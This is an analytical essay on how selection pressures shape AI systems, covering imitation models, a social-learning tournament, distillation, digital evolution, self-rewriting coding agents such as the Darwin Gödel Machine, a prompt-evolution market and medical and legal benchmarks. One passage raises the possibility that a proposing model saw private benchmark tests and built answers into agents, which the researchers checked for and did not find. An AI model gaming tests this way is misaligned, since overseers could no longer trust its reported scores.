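Programs may never reach the limit. In one of Harris's examples, successive designs have fitnesses of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, approaching 1. Locked copies still come to make up nearly the whole population, but later ones keep replacing earlier ones. This resembles an AI developer that keeps improving its models and releases each as a frozen version. Someone who looked only at the systems in use would see almost entirely fixed designs, although each came from a lineage that kept changing.

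If fitness has no upper limit, a new design may be fit enough to outgrow every earlier locked copy. Average fitness then keeps reaching new highs, though a large share of poor designs can keep reappearing.

The contrast suggests that the value of redesigning successors depends on whether the work is bounded or open-ended. Once an invoice reader makes no mistakes and costs almost nothing to run, a redesign can hardly improve on it, so exact copies should do best. A lineage that keeps redesigning its successors has more to gain where new tasks keep appearing. But this is an inference from a very simple model, in which lineages never communicate, merge their code or borrow from each other.

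### When rivals can copy

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, used a thought experiment to examine how natural selection could produce the capacity for culture. The model contains learners, who find out for themselves what works, and imitators, who copy somebody else. According to *Model 18*, an online account of the experiment, imitators spread when copying takes less effort than learning, and the two types then coexist. But the population's average fitness is the same as if everyone were a learner.

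Here is a version with numbers. The right behaviour is worth 10. Learners always find it, but pay 3 to do so, which leaves them with 7. Imitators copy a random member of the previous generation for nothing. In each generation there is a 10% chance that the environment changes and makes the old behaviour worthless. If imitators make up a share s of the population, the long-run probability that an imitator is right is

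0.9(1 − s) / (1 − 0.9s).

| Share of imitators | Chance that an imitator is right | Imitator's average payoff | Learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 90% | 9.0 | 7 |
| 50% | 82% | 8.2 | 7 |
| 74% | 70% | 7.0 | 7 |
| 90% | 47% | 4.7 | 7 |

The first imitators nearly always copy a learner, so their information is at most one generation old. As imitators spread, they increasingly copy one another, and the information gets older. They stop spreading at about 74% of the population, where imitators and learners both get 7, the same as if nobody copied.

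Imitators can't spread if learners lose less than 1 by learning, because imitators lose an average of 1 (10% of 10) by being out of date. If learners lose more than that, imitators do spread, reaching about 89% of the population when the loss is 5. Selection then reduces learners to a small minority but doesn't eliminate them, because imitators depend on what learners find out.

Later researchers looked for ways copying could benefit everyone. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* reports that adding age groups to Rogers's model makes no difference, and that copying benefits everyone only if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate. It also describes an earlier finding that "critical social learning" outcompetes both pure learning and pure imitation. Individuals using this strategy copy first, then learn for themselves if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory.

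In the numerical example, a critical learner copies successfully 90% of the time when everyone in the previous generation was right. The other 10% of the time, it has to learn for itself, which reduces its payoff from 10 to 7. Its average payoff is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 7 = 9.7, minus a deduction for checking whether the copied behaviour works. An AI system that starts from copied knowledge and learns only what is missing would follow the same strategy.

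### A tournament of copiers

In Rogers's model, imitators succeed because copying takes little effort. In *Why Copy Others?*, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010) removed that advantage, offered €10,000 for the best learning strategy, and ran the 104 entries against each other in a simulation.

The environment was a bandit with 100 levers, each standing for a different behaviour. Most payoffs were low and a few were high, and each had a fixed probability of changing in every round. An agent could make one of three moves per round:

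- Innovate, which revealed the exact payoff of a random behaviour that the agent did not know;
- Observe, which revealed, with some error, a behaviour that another agent was using and its payoff;
- Exploit, which used a known behaviour and was the only way to earn anything.

Each agent had a one-in-fifty chance of dying in each round. Agents with higher average earnings were more likely to produce the replacement, which normally inherited its parent's strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population over the last 2,500 of 10,000 rounds. All entries first competed in pairs, then the best ten competed together under a range of conditions.

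Copying won by a wide margin. The winning strategy, discountmachine, and the runner-up both learned almost entirely by observing. When the researchers altered discountmachine to learn only by innovating, it came last among the finalists. The original also dominated the altered version under a wide range of conditions, and the altered version established itself only when payoffs had a 50% chance of changing in every round.

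This happened even though observing used up a turn, just as innovating did. In the first stage, 53% of Observe moves added nothing to the agent's repertoire, mostly because it already knew the behaviour it saw. Copying worked because agents generally use the best behaviour they know. With the tournament's payoff distribution, the best of five random behaviours has a payoff about 2.3 times the average at the time it is discovered, so watching an agent that knows five is far better than trying one at random. When the researchers removed this tendency to use the best known behaviour, copying did badly.

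Good strategies also spent little time learning. They used what they knew for long stretches and learned mainly when payoffs dropped, a sign that the environment had changed. The top two also gave less weight to older information. Suppose a behaviour had a payoff of 10 when an agent last observed it 20 rounds ago, the average payoff is 2, and each payoff has a 5% chance of changing per round. There is about a 36% chance that the behaviour's payoff hasn't changed, so these strategies would estimate it at 0.36 × 10 + 0.64 × 2, or about 4.9. An AI agent could discount its stored notes in the same way.

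Rendell and colleagues let each tournament finalist fill a population alone and found that the strategies that had done better in the tournament tended to have lower average earnings. They describe the effect of heavy copying as parasitic. If everyone only copies, a new behaviour can enter the population only through a copying error. Without such errors, populations of pure copiers could not keep their earnings high. But pure copiers still took the first two places in mixed populations without these errors, because the other strategies kept introducing new behaviours that they could copy.

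The tournament is therefore evidence that selection can favour systems that learn mostly from others, even when this leaves the population worse off. The copiers were still learners, since they kept acquiring behaviours throughout their lives, but they weren't open-ended, because there were only 100 behaviours to learn.

Two features made copying easier than it would be in a market. A lever gave the same reward however many agents pulled it, whereas a company that copies a product usually takes some of the original's sales. Agents also couldn't hide a behaviour while using it or stop a particular rival from watching.

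People copy heavily in open competitions too. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* examined contests in which participants could reuse each other's code. Only 3.8% of entries had at least 50% new lines, and half scored above 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, for similarity to the leading entry at the time. According to *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, economic theory predicts too little exploration when people can't keep their discoveries to themselves, because everyone waits for others to do the exploring. Experimental support for this prediction is mixed.

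### Distillation

An AI developer can copy a rival without access to its weights. In distillation, the developer asks a strong model (the teacher) many questions and trains a cheaper model (the student) to give similar answers. This is much like the Observe move, because the student receives the results of the teacher's training without the failed attempts behind them. Unlike the tournament's agents, the developer can choose questions that the student gets wrong, so it wastes fewer observations on what the student has already learned.

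The comparison is limited because an agent in the tournament usually copied a whole behaviour, whereas a student might match its teacher on familiar questions and fail on unusual ones. The student can also pick up the teacher's mistakes. How well it does depends on the task, and we can't determine this from Rogers's model or the tournament.

Whether copying discourages learning depends largely on how soon the copy arrives. Suppose a developer spends $100 million teaching a model a new skill, which then earns $20 million a month for six months until something better replaces it. Without copying, the developer makes a profit of $20 million. If a rival spends $5 million on distillation and takes half the income after three months, the developer earns only $90 million and loses $10 million, while the rival earns $30 million and makes a profit of $25 million. If the copy took five months instead,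 the developer would still make a profit of $10 million.

If rivals copy new skills so quickly that developers stop paying to create them, the rivals soon have nothing new to copy, much like the imitators in Rogers's model. A developer can slow the copying by limiting access to its best model. Some lessons are also hard to copy or not worth copying. For example, an agent's knowledge of one company's suppliers may never appear in answers that outsiders can see, and most outsiders would have little use for it anyway. What an agent learns after deployment may therefore be easier to protect than a general skill that every customer can observe.

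Developers can also distil their own models, which is a form of inheritance. A company could run one expensive system that keeps learning and use its answers to train a cheap model with fixed behaviour. It could sell a million copies of the fixed model without selling the learner. Selection among the products would then favour fixed systems, but the company would keep the learner as long as it kept producing better fixed models.

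## What have populations of digital agents evolved?

Researchers can test some of these ideas by letting agents reproduce in a computer and observing which behaviour spreads. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) lists Tierra and Avida among the early examples. Both simulate life as programs that copy themselves and mutate.

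An experiment with digital agents can show whether selection favours learning only if some agents can learn and others can't. Researchers decide which traits can vary when they write the simulation, so readers need to know those choices to interpret the results.

### Learning that becomes inborn

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated organisms whose neural networks had 20 possible connections. Only one of the 1,048,576 combinations of connections was useful, and all the others were equally useless. Each connection had its own gene, with three forms that made the connection present, made it absent, or left a switch for the organism to set during its life.

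An organism learned by trying random settings of its switches. If it found the good network, it kept those settings for life but did not pass them on. Its offspring inherited genes, including the genes for switches, and had to start guessing again.

Without switches that learning can set, an organism with 19 connections right leaves no more offspring than one with none right, so evolution can find the good network only by luck. In the simulation, evolution found it only when the organisms could learn, and did so after producing far fewer organisms than the million or so that a blind search would need.

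Learning mattered because it gave an advantage to organisms that had only some of the correct genes. Suppose an organism can make 1,000 guesses in its life and all the genes that aren't switches are correct. With 20 switches, its chance of finding the good network is about 0.1%. With 15 it is 3%, and with 10 it is 62%. A correct gene therefore raises fitness long before the other 19 are correct. Houghton (2024) says that learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

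As correct genes spread, each generation has less to learn. Behaviour that ancestors had to learn becomes inborn, even though organisms do not inherit the settings their parents learned. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896.

Evolution replaced only part of the learning, however. Hinton and Nowlan found very little selection for fixing the last few connections, because an organism can find the right settings of a few switches almost at once. In the example with 1,000 guesses, reducing the switches left to learn from ten to nine raises the chance of success from 62% to 86%. Going from three to two saves an average of four guesses, which hardly matters in a life of 1,000. So some learning can persist even in a static environment, because it takes so few guesses.

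Hinton and Nowlan distinguish their argument from the usual one, that learning is useful because the environment is unpredictable. In their simulation, the right answer never changed, and learning was useful because the answer was hard to find. Learning may have helped the fruit flies that got better at it in a constant environment for a similar reason, since their innate preference was not yet right.

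AI developers can make learned behaviour inborn more directly, by building what their agents have learned into the next release. Animals can't do this because, as Hinton and Nowlan point out, an organism would have to work out which genes would produce what it had learned, which is generally very hard to compute. Developers avoid this problem when they can copy the notes or weights that learning changed.

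The simulation also exaggerates how much learning helps. Hinton and Nowlan chose a problem that evolution alone could hardly solve, and they say the effect is of little interest if small genetic improvements already lead towards a solution. Mating made the problem harder still, because if a well-adapted organism mated with a different one, their offspring would probably not inherit its combination of genes. Developers can copy a good program exactly, so AI doesn't have this difficulty.

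The organisms also had to recognise the good network when they found it. A coding agent can often do something similar by testing its code, but an agent that writes business strategies may wait years to learn whether its advice was good.

### Inheriting a sense of what is good

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992), Ackley and Littman examined whether learning can work when natural selection is the only feedback. Organisms in their simulated world lived or died, but received no other signal of whether they had acted well.

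Evolution can get around this by supplying the feedback itself. *Learning and evolution*, a review that cites their work, explains that evolution may turn what an individual senses into its own reinforcement signals. For example, a creature might be born tending to treat the sight of food as a reward, and then learn which movements bring food into view. A creature born with the opposite tendency would learn to avoid food and would starve, so its lineage would soon disappear.

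Ackley and Littman found that evolution and learning together were more successful than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation. They also ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit to test its long-term stability.

This is evidence for combining learning with inherited behaviour, as an AI agent with fixed goals and a growing store of notes would. But the measure was whether populations survived, and a trait can help a whole population last without spreading inside it. A trait can also spread without benefiting the population, as imitation does in Rogers's model.

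### Foragers without a goal

More recent experiments use neuroevolution, in which mutation and selection change the weights of neural networks. Experimenters usually score each network and breed from the best. Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) used no score in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*. An agent reproduced if it kept its energy above a threshold for long enough, and died if its energy fell too low.

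The world was a grid of 200 by 400 cells in which thousands of agents looked for food. Food grew back faster near existing food, so agents that ate everything around them could ruin the area for themselves and their offspring. It also grew back faster at one end of the map. The researchers ran each simulation for a million steps without resetting the world or the population.

Each agent's network had a memory component, so the agent could in principle adapt during its life even though its weights stayed the same. (The bandit-playing networks of Lange and Sprekeler learned in this way.) Mutation changed the weights only when an agent reproduced. The experimenters fixed the network's structure, the available actions and the rules for reproduction.

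Two strategies evolved and persisted side by side. Some agents travelled in mostly straight lines and ate what they came across. Others stayed near a patch of food, ate sparingly and waited for it to spread. An earlier study in a similar world ended with only one strategy, but its agents were simpler and reproduced according to a fitness score, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. The result shows that one world can support two kinds of specialist without anyone designing separate niches.

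To test whether agents adapted during their lives, Hamon and colleagues took 50 of them from the end of a run and put each one alone in small test worlds with different amounts of food. They divided the time into blocks of 20 steps and measured greediness as the share of blocks with visible food in which the agent ate. An agent that saw food in ten blocks and ate in six of them would score 60%.

Nine of the 50 changed their behaviour significantly with the amount of food, becoming greedier when it was scarce and holding back when it was plentiful. In another test, where agents could reproduce, average consumption rose when newcomers appeared but later fell again.

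Hamon and colleagues describe this as adaptation within a lifetime. It is weaker evidence of learning, because an agent could follow an inborn rule such as "wait if there is plenty of food in view" without remembering anything. They left for later work the question of how much memory contributed. The evidence is also thin, because the population collapsed in three of the five runs and the detailed analysis covers only one run.

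### Larger worlds and better senses

Bejjani and colleagues worked at a much larger scale, with populations of more than 60,000 agents on grids of up to 1,024 by 1,024 cells. Again there was no score. An agent needed water, energy and a material called biomass, and could make a mutated copy of itself once it had collected enough of them.

The most interesting behaviour, which the researchers call mining, evolved on a map with sea on one side and a beach on the other. Agents walked inland to eat biomass, then returned to the water to drink. The biomass came from earlier agents that had wandered onto the beach and died there because they couldn't find their way back. Since the total amount of biomass was constant, these deaths left less in the water and the population shrank, but the beach became a rich source of food for any agent that could make the round trip.

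The experiment used worlds of five sizes, with and without an inbuilt compass that showed an agent which way it was facing. Each combination had four runs of up to two million steps.

| Cells per side | Starting population | With compass: mining evolved | With compass: died out | No compass: mining evolved | No compass: died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
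| 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Four runs per condition is a small sample, so Bejjani and colleagues added 192 more at two of the world sizes, 128 and 512 cells. Populations died out at about 25 times the rate in the smaller world, and mining evolved at about six times the rate in the larger one. A large population is less likely to die out by chance, and it produces more mutants, one of which may have the useful behaviour.

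The researchers counted any fall of at least 10% in the biomass on land as mining. When agents had a compass, this biomass fell by 11% to 16% in the largest worlds and by 35% to 49% in the 256-cell worlds. Mining therefore evolved reliably in the largest worlds, but agents there cleared a smaller share of the beach.

In another set of runs, agents could attack each other, and some could see a patch of seven by seven cells. In the 512-cell ocean, populations with vision averaged 16,345 agents, compared with 7,323 without it. Agents with vision attacked less often but made about 0.75 kills per attack, while blind agents made 0.38. The comparison of kills is less reliable because blind agents sometimes crowded together, so a single attack could hit several.

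Agents with vision could find food and prey on each other, so some breadth of behaviour evolved without a list of goals. Leaving out a goal does not by itself make the agents open-ended, however, because the researchers still kept behaviour within narrow limits by fixing the sensors and the nine actions an agent could take.

The agents could not have evolved to learn within their lifetimes, because their networks had no memory and their weights never changed after birth. An agent's age, health and supplies could affect what it did next, but two agents with the same network and the same sensor readings would choose each action with the same probability, whatever had happened to them before. In the terms of the Price equation, the variance in learning was zero. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, quotes the study's leader,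 Aaron Walsman: "There's no learning signal, so the only way an agent changes is through mutation."

On an island, an agent that walks straight east or west will always reach water, and mining evolved there in all four runs with a compass. No such simple rule works around a lake or a channel, where mining evolved in two of four runs and three of four, respectively, and the other populations died out. Agents on these two maps might do better if they could remember the route they had taken, provided that the benefit outweighed any disadvantage of the larger network.

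Walsman says the work is not meant to produce a new way of engineering AI systems soon. It matters here mainly because the same selection pressure had different results depending on population size and what the agents could sense. If few firms offer learning agents, or the agents can't get useful feedback, a good learning design may never spread.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Random mutation supplied the variation in these simulations, but a coding agent can create variation deliberately by editing its own program. Computer scientists had already imagined an ideal self-editing program, the Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. After each change, their system runs the new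 agent on a coding benchmark to check whether it works and how well it scores.

The starting agent was a language model with frozen weights and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each step, the system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A separate language model read records of the parent's failures and proposed an improvement, which the parent then wrote into a copy of its own code. The new agent joined the archive if it could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. Running 80 steps on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in Python software, took about two weeks.

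The choice of parent depended on an agent's score, α, and on how many working offspring, n, it already had. The probability of choosing an agent was proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

The first factor is larger for agents with high scores, and the second is larger for agents with few offspring. For an agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four offspring, the product is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. For one that solves 40% and has none, it is 0.27, so that agent is 2.7 times as likely to become the next parent. An agent's fitness, meaning its rate of reproduction, therefore depended partly on how little the system had explored the path from that agent.

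The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks researchers tested it on, up from 20.0% for the original agent. It had acquired a tool for viewing and editing parts of a file, whereas the original could only replace the whole file. It also made several attempts at a problem and used another language model to choose between them.

Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. They repeated the comparison on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages.

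| Version | Parent of the next agent | Who writes the change | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | – | – | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | Any agent in the archive, by the formula | The parent | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent only | The highest scorer so far | The parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No self-modification | Any agent in the archive | The starting agent | 39.0% | 28.0% |
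| No archive | The latest agent that still works | The parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The score on SWE-bench rose by 19 points when the starting agent wrote all the changes. Letting improved agents write them added another 11. Self-modification therefore helped, but more than half of the gain did not depend on it.

The version without an archive did so badly that comparing against it overstates the benefit of open-ended search. It had to keep building on its latest agent, even after a change that made the agent worse. Few developers would work that way, since they can go back to an earlier version. A fairer baseline always builds on the best agent, and the full method beat it by about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot.

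The search gained those extra points by building on weaker agents too. In the SWE-bench run, the line of descent that led to the best agent included two agents, at steps 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. A search that only followed the current best would probably have abandoned both. A lineage may have to get worse before it can improve, as with the networks that could not reach a learning strategy by small improvements.

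### How far to trust the scores

On Polyglot, the researchers compared the versions on only 50 tasks. The full method solved 19 (38%) and the version that built on the best agent solved 15 (30%), a difference of four tasks. Three runs of the full method averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which suggests that its own result was not a fluke. Zhang and colleagues do not report repeated runs for SWE-bench, where one run is expensive.

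Choosing the best of dozens of agents on a small test also tends to select a lucky one. When the researchers tested the starting agent and the best agent on the whole Polyglot benchmark, the starting agent's score rose only from 14.0% to 14.2%, while the best agent's fell from 38.0% to 30.7%. The gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5, though the best agent still scored more than twice as high as the starting agent.

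Some of the progress on SWE-bench could also have been false, because the model that proposed improvements could see the benchmark's private tests and might have built the answers into an agent. The researchers inspected the changes and found no sign of this.

They also tested the agents on work the search had not selected them for. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. The best agent from the Polyglot run scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. When they put a newer language model into the agent from the SWE-bench run, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent with the same model.

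The Polyglot agent's improvements carried over less well to other models. With the two that the researchers tried, it beat the starting agent by only 1.3 and 1.2 points. Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the improvements are general. That seems right for the SWE-bench agent, but much less so for the Polyglot agent. These tests involved only coding, so they don't show that either agent's improvements extend to other kinds of work.

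### An open-ended search and its product

Zhang and colleagues describe their method as open-ended, citing Hughes and co-authors (2024), who define a system as open-ended if it can keep producing things that an observer finds new and can learn from. The archive comes closer to meeting this definition than any agent in it does. Each agent's code stays the same while it works through the benchmark, and what it learns from one problem does not help it with the next. The lineage improves because new agents inherit changes to the code.

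The agents could change their prompts, tools and working methods, but the experimenters fixed the direction of the search by choosing the benchmark, the language models and the rules for selecting parents. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a truly open-ended process would not tie improvement to a single objective, and they suggest letting the tasks evolve too.

A company could therefore run an open-ended search and sell unchanging copies of the best agent as a functional product, much as it could keep a learner in-house and sell fixed models distilled from it. The experiment does not test whether such products would spread, because the versions ran separately and never competed for customers or computing power.

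Other systems relax some of these restrictions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which preceded the Darwin Gödel Machine, and Hyperagents, which followed it, as systems that can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. It reports gains in more than one domain and calls the systems fully open-ended. That term describes what the search can change, but an agent taken out of the search could still be a fixed product.

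The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the search picks parents. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it judges an agent by how productive its whole line of descendants is. An agent that scores 35% but has descendants that reach 50% could then be a better parent than one that scores 45% but whose descendants never exceed 45%. This is close to Harris's point that a program's long-run success depends on what its descendants can do.

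The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a software problem. Because it adapts in use, it is a better candidate for an open-ended learner than a finished agent built by the Darwin Gödel Machine. Whether it is one depends on whether it keeps its new tools and builds on them in later jobs, so that its skills can accumulate. If it starts every job from the same code, it is closer to the Core War programs, which could rewrite themselves during a battle but began the next one unchanged.

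## What have AI markets selected for?

A market can change a trait in AI agents even when nobody is paying for that trait. Pilgrim and colleagues showed this with populations of 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions for money. Every agent ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and only their system prompts differed. When an agent went bankrupt, the simulation replaced it with a new agent whose prompt was an altered copy of a successful agent's.

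Each run lasted 25 rounds, with one question per round, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer. The other had no fines but charged agents 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. The simulation picked each new agent's parent at random from the five most profitable survivors, and the language model rewrote the parent's prompt. The simulation did not show the payment rules to the agents or to the model that rewrote the prompts.

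A third population had no payments. The simulation removed two agents at random in each round and replaced them with altered copies of others, also picked at random. This neutral control measures how far prompts change through rewriting alone. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Market | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
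| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

By the end, prompts in the accuracy market told agents to work step by step and check their calculations. One prompt in the token market included the words "You are a silent calculator".

Selection can favour an agent that loses money, as long as it loses less than its rivals. In the accuracy market, an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even, and an agent with 37% accuracy lost an average of 215 units per round. In the token market, the average agent was still losing money at the end, since it received 100 units for an answer and paid 160 for the tokens.

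### Correlated traits

The token market did not select on accuracy directly, but accuracy collapsed because agents that wrote less also calculated worse. When two traits vary together, selection on one also changes the other. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was nearly as high in the neutral population, so it came from the language model and not from the market. Language models are better at long calculations when they write out the steps.

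The neutral control also changes how large the two effects look. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67% without any selection. This rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but rewriting may tend to make prompts more careful. Compared with 67%, the accuracy market added 27 points and the token market took away 57. (The neutral population replaced more than twice as many agents per round as the accuracy market, so it had more rewriting, and 27 points may be an underestimate.)

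Chance also eliminated most of the founding lineages. Of the original 20, an average of 6.7 survived in the neutral population, 5.1 in the accuracy market and 1.3 in the token market. If a product line disappears from a small market, that alone is weak evidence that it was worse.

If a buyer charged for tokens and also fined wrong answers, the typical agent from the accuracy market would beat the typical agent from the token market, because it would save 420 units per question in fines and spend only 283 more on tokens. If the buyer noticed only half of the wrong answers, the saving would drop to 210 and the token-market agent would win. The accuracy-market agent would win only if the buyer caught just over two-thirds of the mistakes. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that most real systems limit or charge for tokens, and that in some kinds of work nobody checks the answers.

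The experiment can't show whether selection favours learning, because no agent had a memory or received feedback. It doesn't test breadth either, since it used only one kind of question. But correlated traits suggest how a market could select against learning without anyone intending it. An agent that keeps notes has to read them, and reading was free in this simulation. Real providers charge for it, although *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) reports that writing a token typically costs four to eight times as much as reading one.

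If writing a token costs five times as much as reading one, a fixed agent that writes 500 tokens per task costs as much as reading 2,500. A learning agent that writes the same amount but also reads 5,000 tokens of notes per task costs three times as much. A buyer who compares costs without measuring whether the notes improve the work will choose the fixed agent.

### General and specialised products in medicine

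AI products differ in many ways, and few buyers publish their reasons for choosing one. Much of the evidence on breadth therefore comes from benchmarks, which measure quality rather than fitness. In medicine, two comparisons from the summer of 2026 gave opposite results.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence, a specialised tool that answers doctors' questions, with three general models. The test used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June. In their own specialties, 149 other doctors compared pairs of answers without knowing which system had produced them. The table shows the share of comparisons each system won minus the share it lost, in percentage points.

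| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

On accuracy, the doctors preferred OpenEvidence in about 41% of its comparisons with the general model, preferred the general model in about 17%, and saw no difference in about 42%.

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports the opposite result from Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. They found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat both OpenEvidence and a rival specialised tool, UpToDate Expert AI. A panel of AI models graded the answers to 500 benchmark questions, and 12 doctors graded the answers to 100 questions based on real queries.

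Both studies have possible conflicts of interest. OpenEvidence ran the survey for Feng and colleagues and paid the doctors. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors it contacted completed the evaluation. The company accuses the NYU researchers of asking for access to its system to build a competing product, and of not disclosing this. Oermann says they disclosed their relevant interests as the rules required.

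The two studies may disagree partly because they used different questions. According to Feng and colleagues, the NYU team took its real questions from an organisation's ChatGPT account. So in each study, the winner was the kind of system that doctors had originally chosen for those questions. If doctors already send different questions to different tools, both results could be right. But this can't be the full explanation, because both teams also used questions from HealthBench, a public benchmark, and disagreed on those too.

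Adam Rodman, a doctor whom Spichak interviewed, uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as drug doses and takes difficult cases to a general model. As long as many doctors divide their questions this way, specialised and general products can both keep their customers. According to the company, about 40% of physicians use OpenEvidence. Its success is evidence that a specialised product can spread alongside powerful general ones, but it does not show that the model inside the product is narrow.

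Turning a language model into a specialised clinical agent can also make it expensive to run. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which such agents were modestly more accurate than plain language models but in some settings used more than ten times as many tokens. If a plain answer costs 2 cents, an agent's costs 20 cents, and accuracy rises by three points, each additional correct answer costs $6, which is worth paying to prevent a wrong diagnosis but not to correct an appointment reminder.

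### Medical models and the general models they came from

Comparing a fine-tuned medical model with the general model it came from gives a cleaner test of specialisation. In *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024), medical models consistently beat general LLaMA-2 models of the same size on clinical reasoning, but *BRIDGE* (2025) found that most medical models did worse than their general counterparts, partly because developers had built them on outdated base models.

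This delay can hide a benefit from specialising. If fine-tuning adds six points and new general models gain half a point per month, the specialist loses its lead after a year, unless its developer repeats the fine-tuning on a newer base model. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* also found that most medical models were no better than several general ones, but warns that the models differed in age and size as well as specialisation.

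Google's MedGemma avoids some of this problem because it is a medical version of Gemma 3, a recent general model. Its results still depend on the task. *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026) tested models on wound photographs they had not seen before. ChatGPT scored 72.5% and Claude 62.1%, ahead of the medical models. Neither version of MedGemma beat Gemma 3, so medical training brought no measurable improvement on this task.

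On other medical images, however, *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma beat much larger general models and lost only a little general ability. The computing cost of running its smallest version was about one five-hundredth that of the most expensive model in the comparison. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialists often beat generalists on the types of image they were trained on but performed poorly on rare types.

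*PsychiatryBench* found a similar division in text. MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to the 80.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general model. MedGemma beat nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders, but it scored 81.7% on management plans, compared with 96.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A specialist model for routine sorting can be very small. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a model with 0.1 billion weights, trained on one hospital's records to sort patients' requests. It did better than both a specialised medical model and a general model about 70 times its size. The comparison was uneven, because neither of those models had trained on the hospital's data. But a hospital that has such records could reasonably choose a small specialist.

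Specialised models seem to do best where the task is well defined and examples are plentiful, while general models have the advantage in open-ended reasoning and unusual cases. Two buyers in the same hospital would therefore select for different designs if one had millions of similar requests and the other had a few hundred difficult ones.

### What legal benchmarks leave out

In law, the difference in accuracy between specialised and general AI systems seems to have become small. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, tested three specialised legal tools and ChatGPT on legal research in October 2025. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that both kinds of system were more accurate than human lawyers, but the legal tools were better at citing sources, possibly because they have access to proprietary legal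 databases. If so, part of the legal tools' advantage comes from data that its owners can withhold from rivals, and a better general model would not remove that part.

The test covered only 200 questions about US law. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) adds that at least one major vendor took part but then kept its results private. Vendors have more reason to hide bad results than good ones, so published scores may make specialised tools look better than they are.

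An earlier study suggests that marketing can also affect which tools spread. *Hallucination-Free* (2025) tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters when some vendors were advertising their products as free of hallucinations (invented or false content). The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. This was less often than GPT-4, but buyers who relied on the advertising would have overestimated the specialised tools' advantage.

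### Measuring usage

Usage data measure fitness more closely than benchmark scores do, although the unit of measurement matters. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many language models. They found substantial use of open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), much creative role-play and coding, and growing use of agents.

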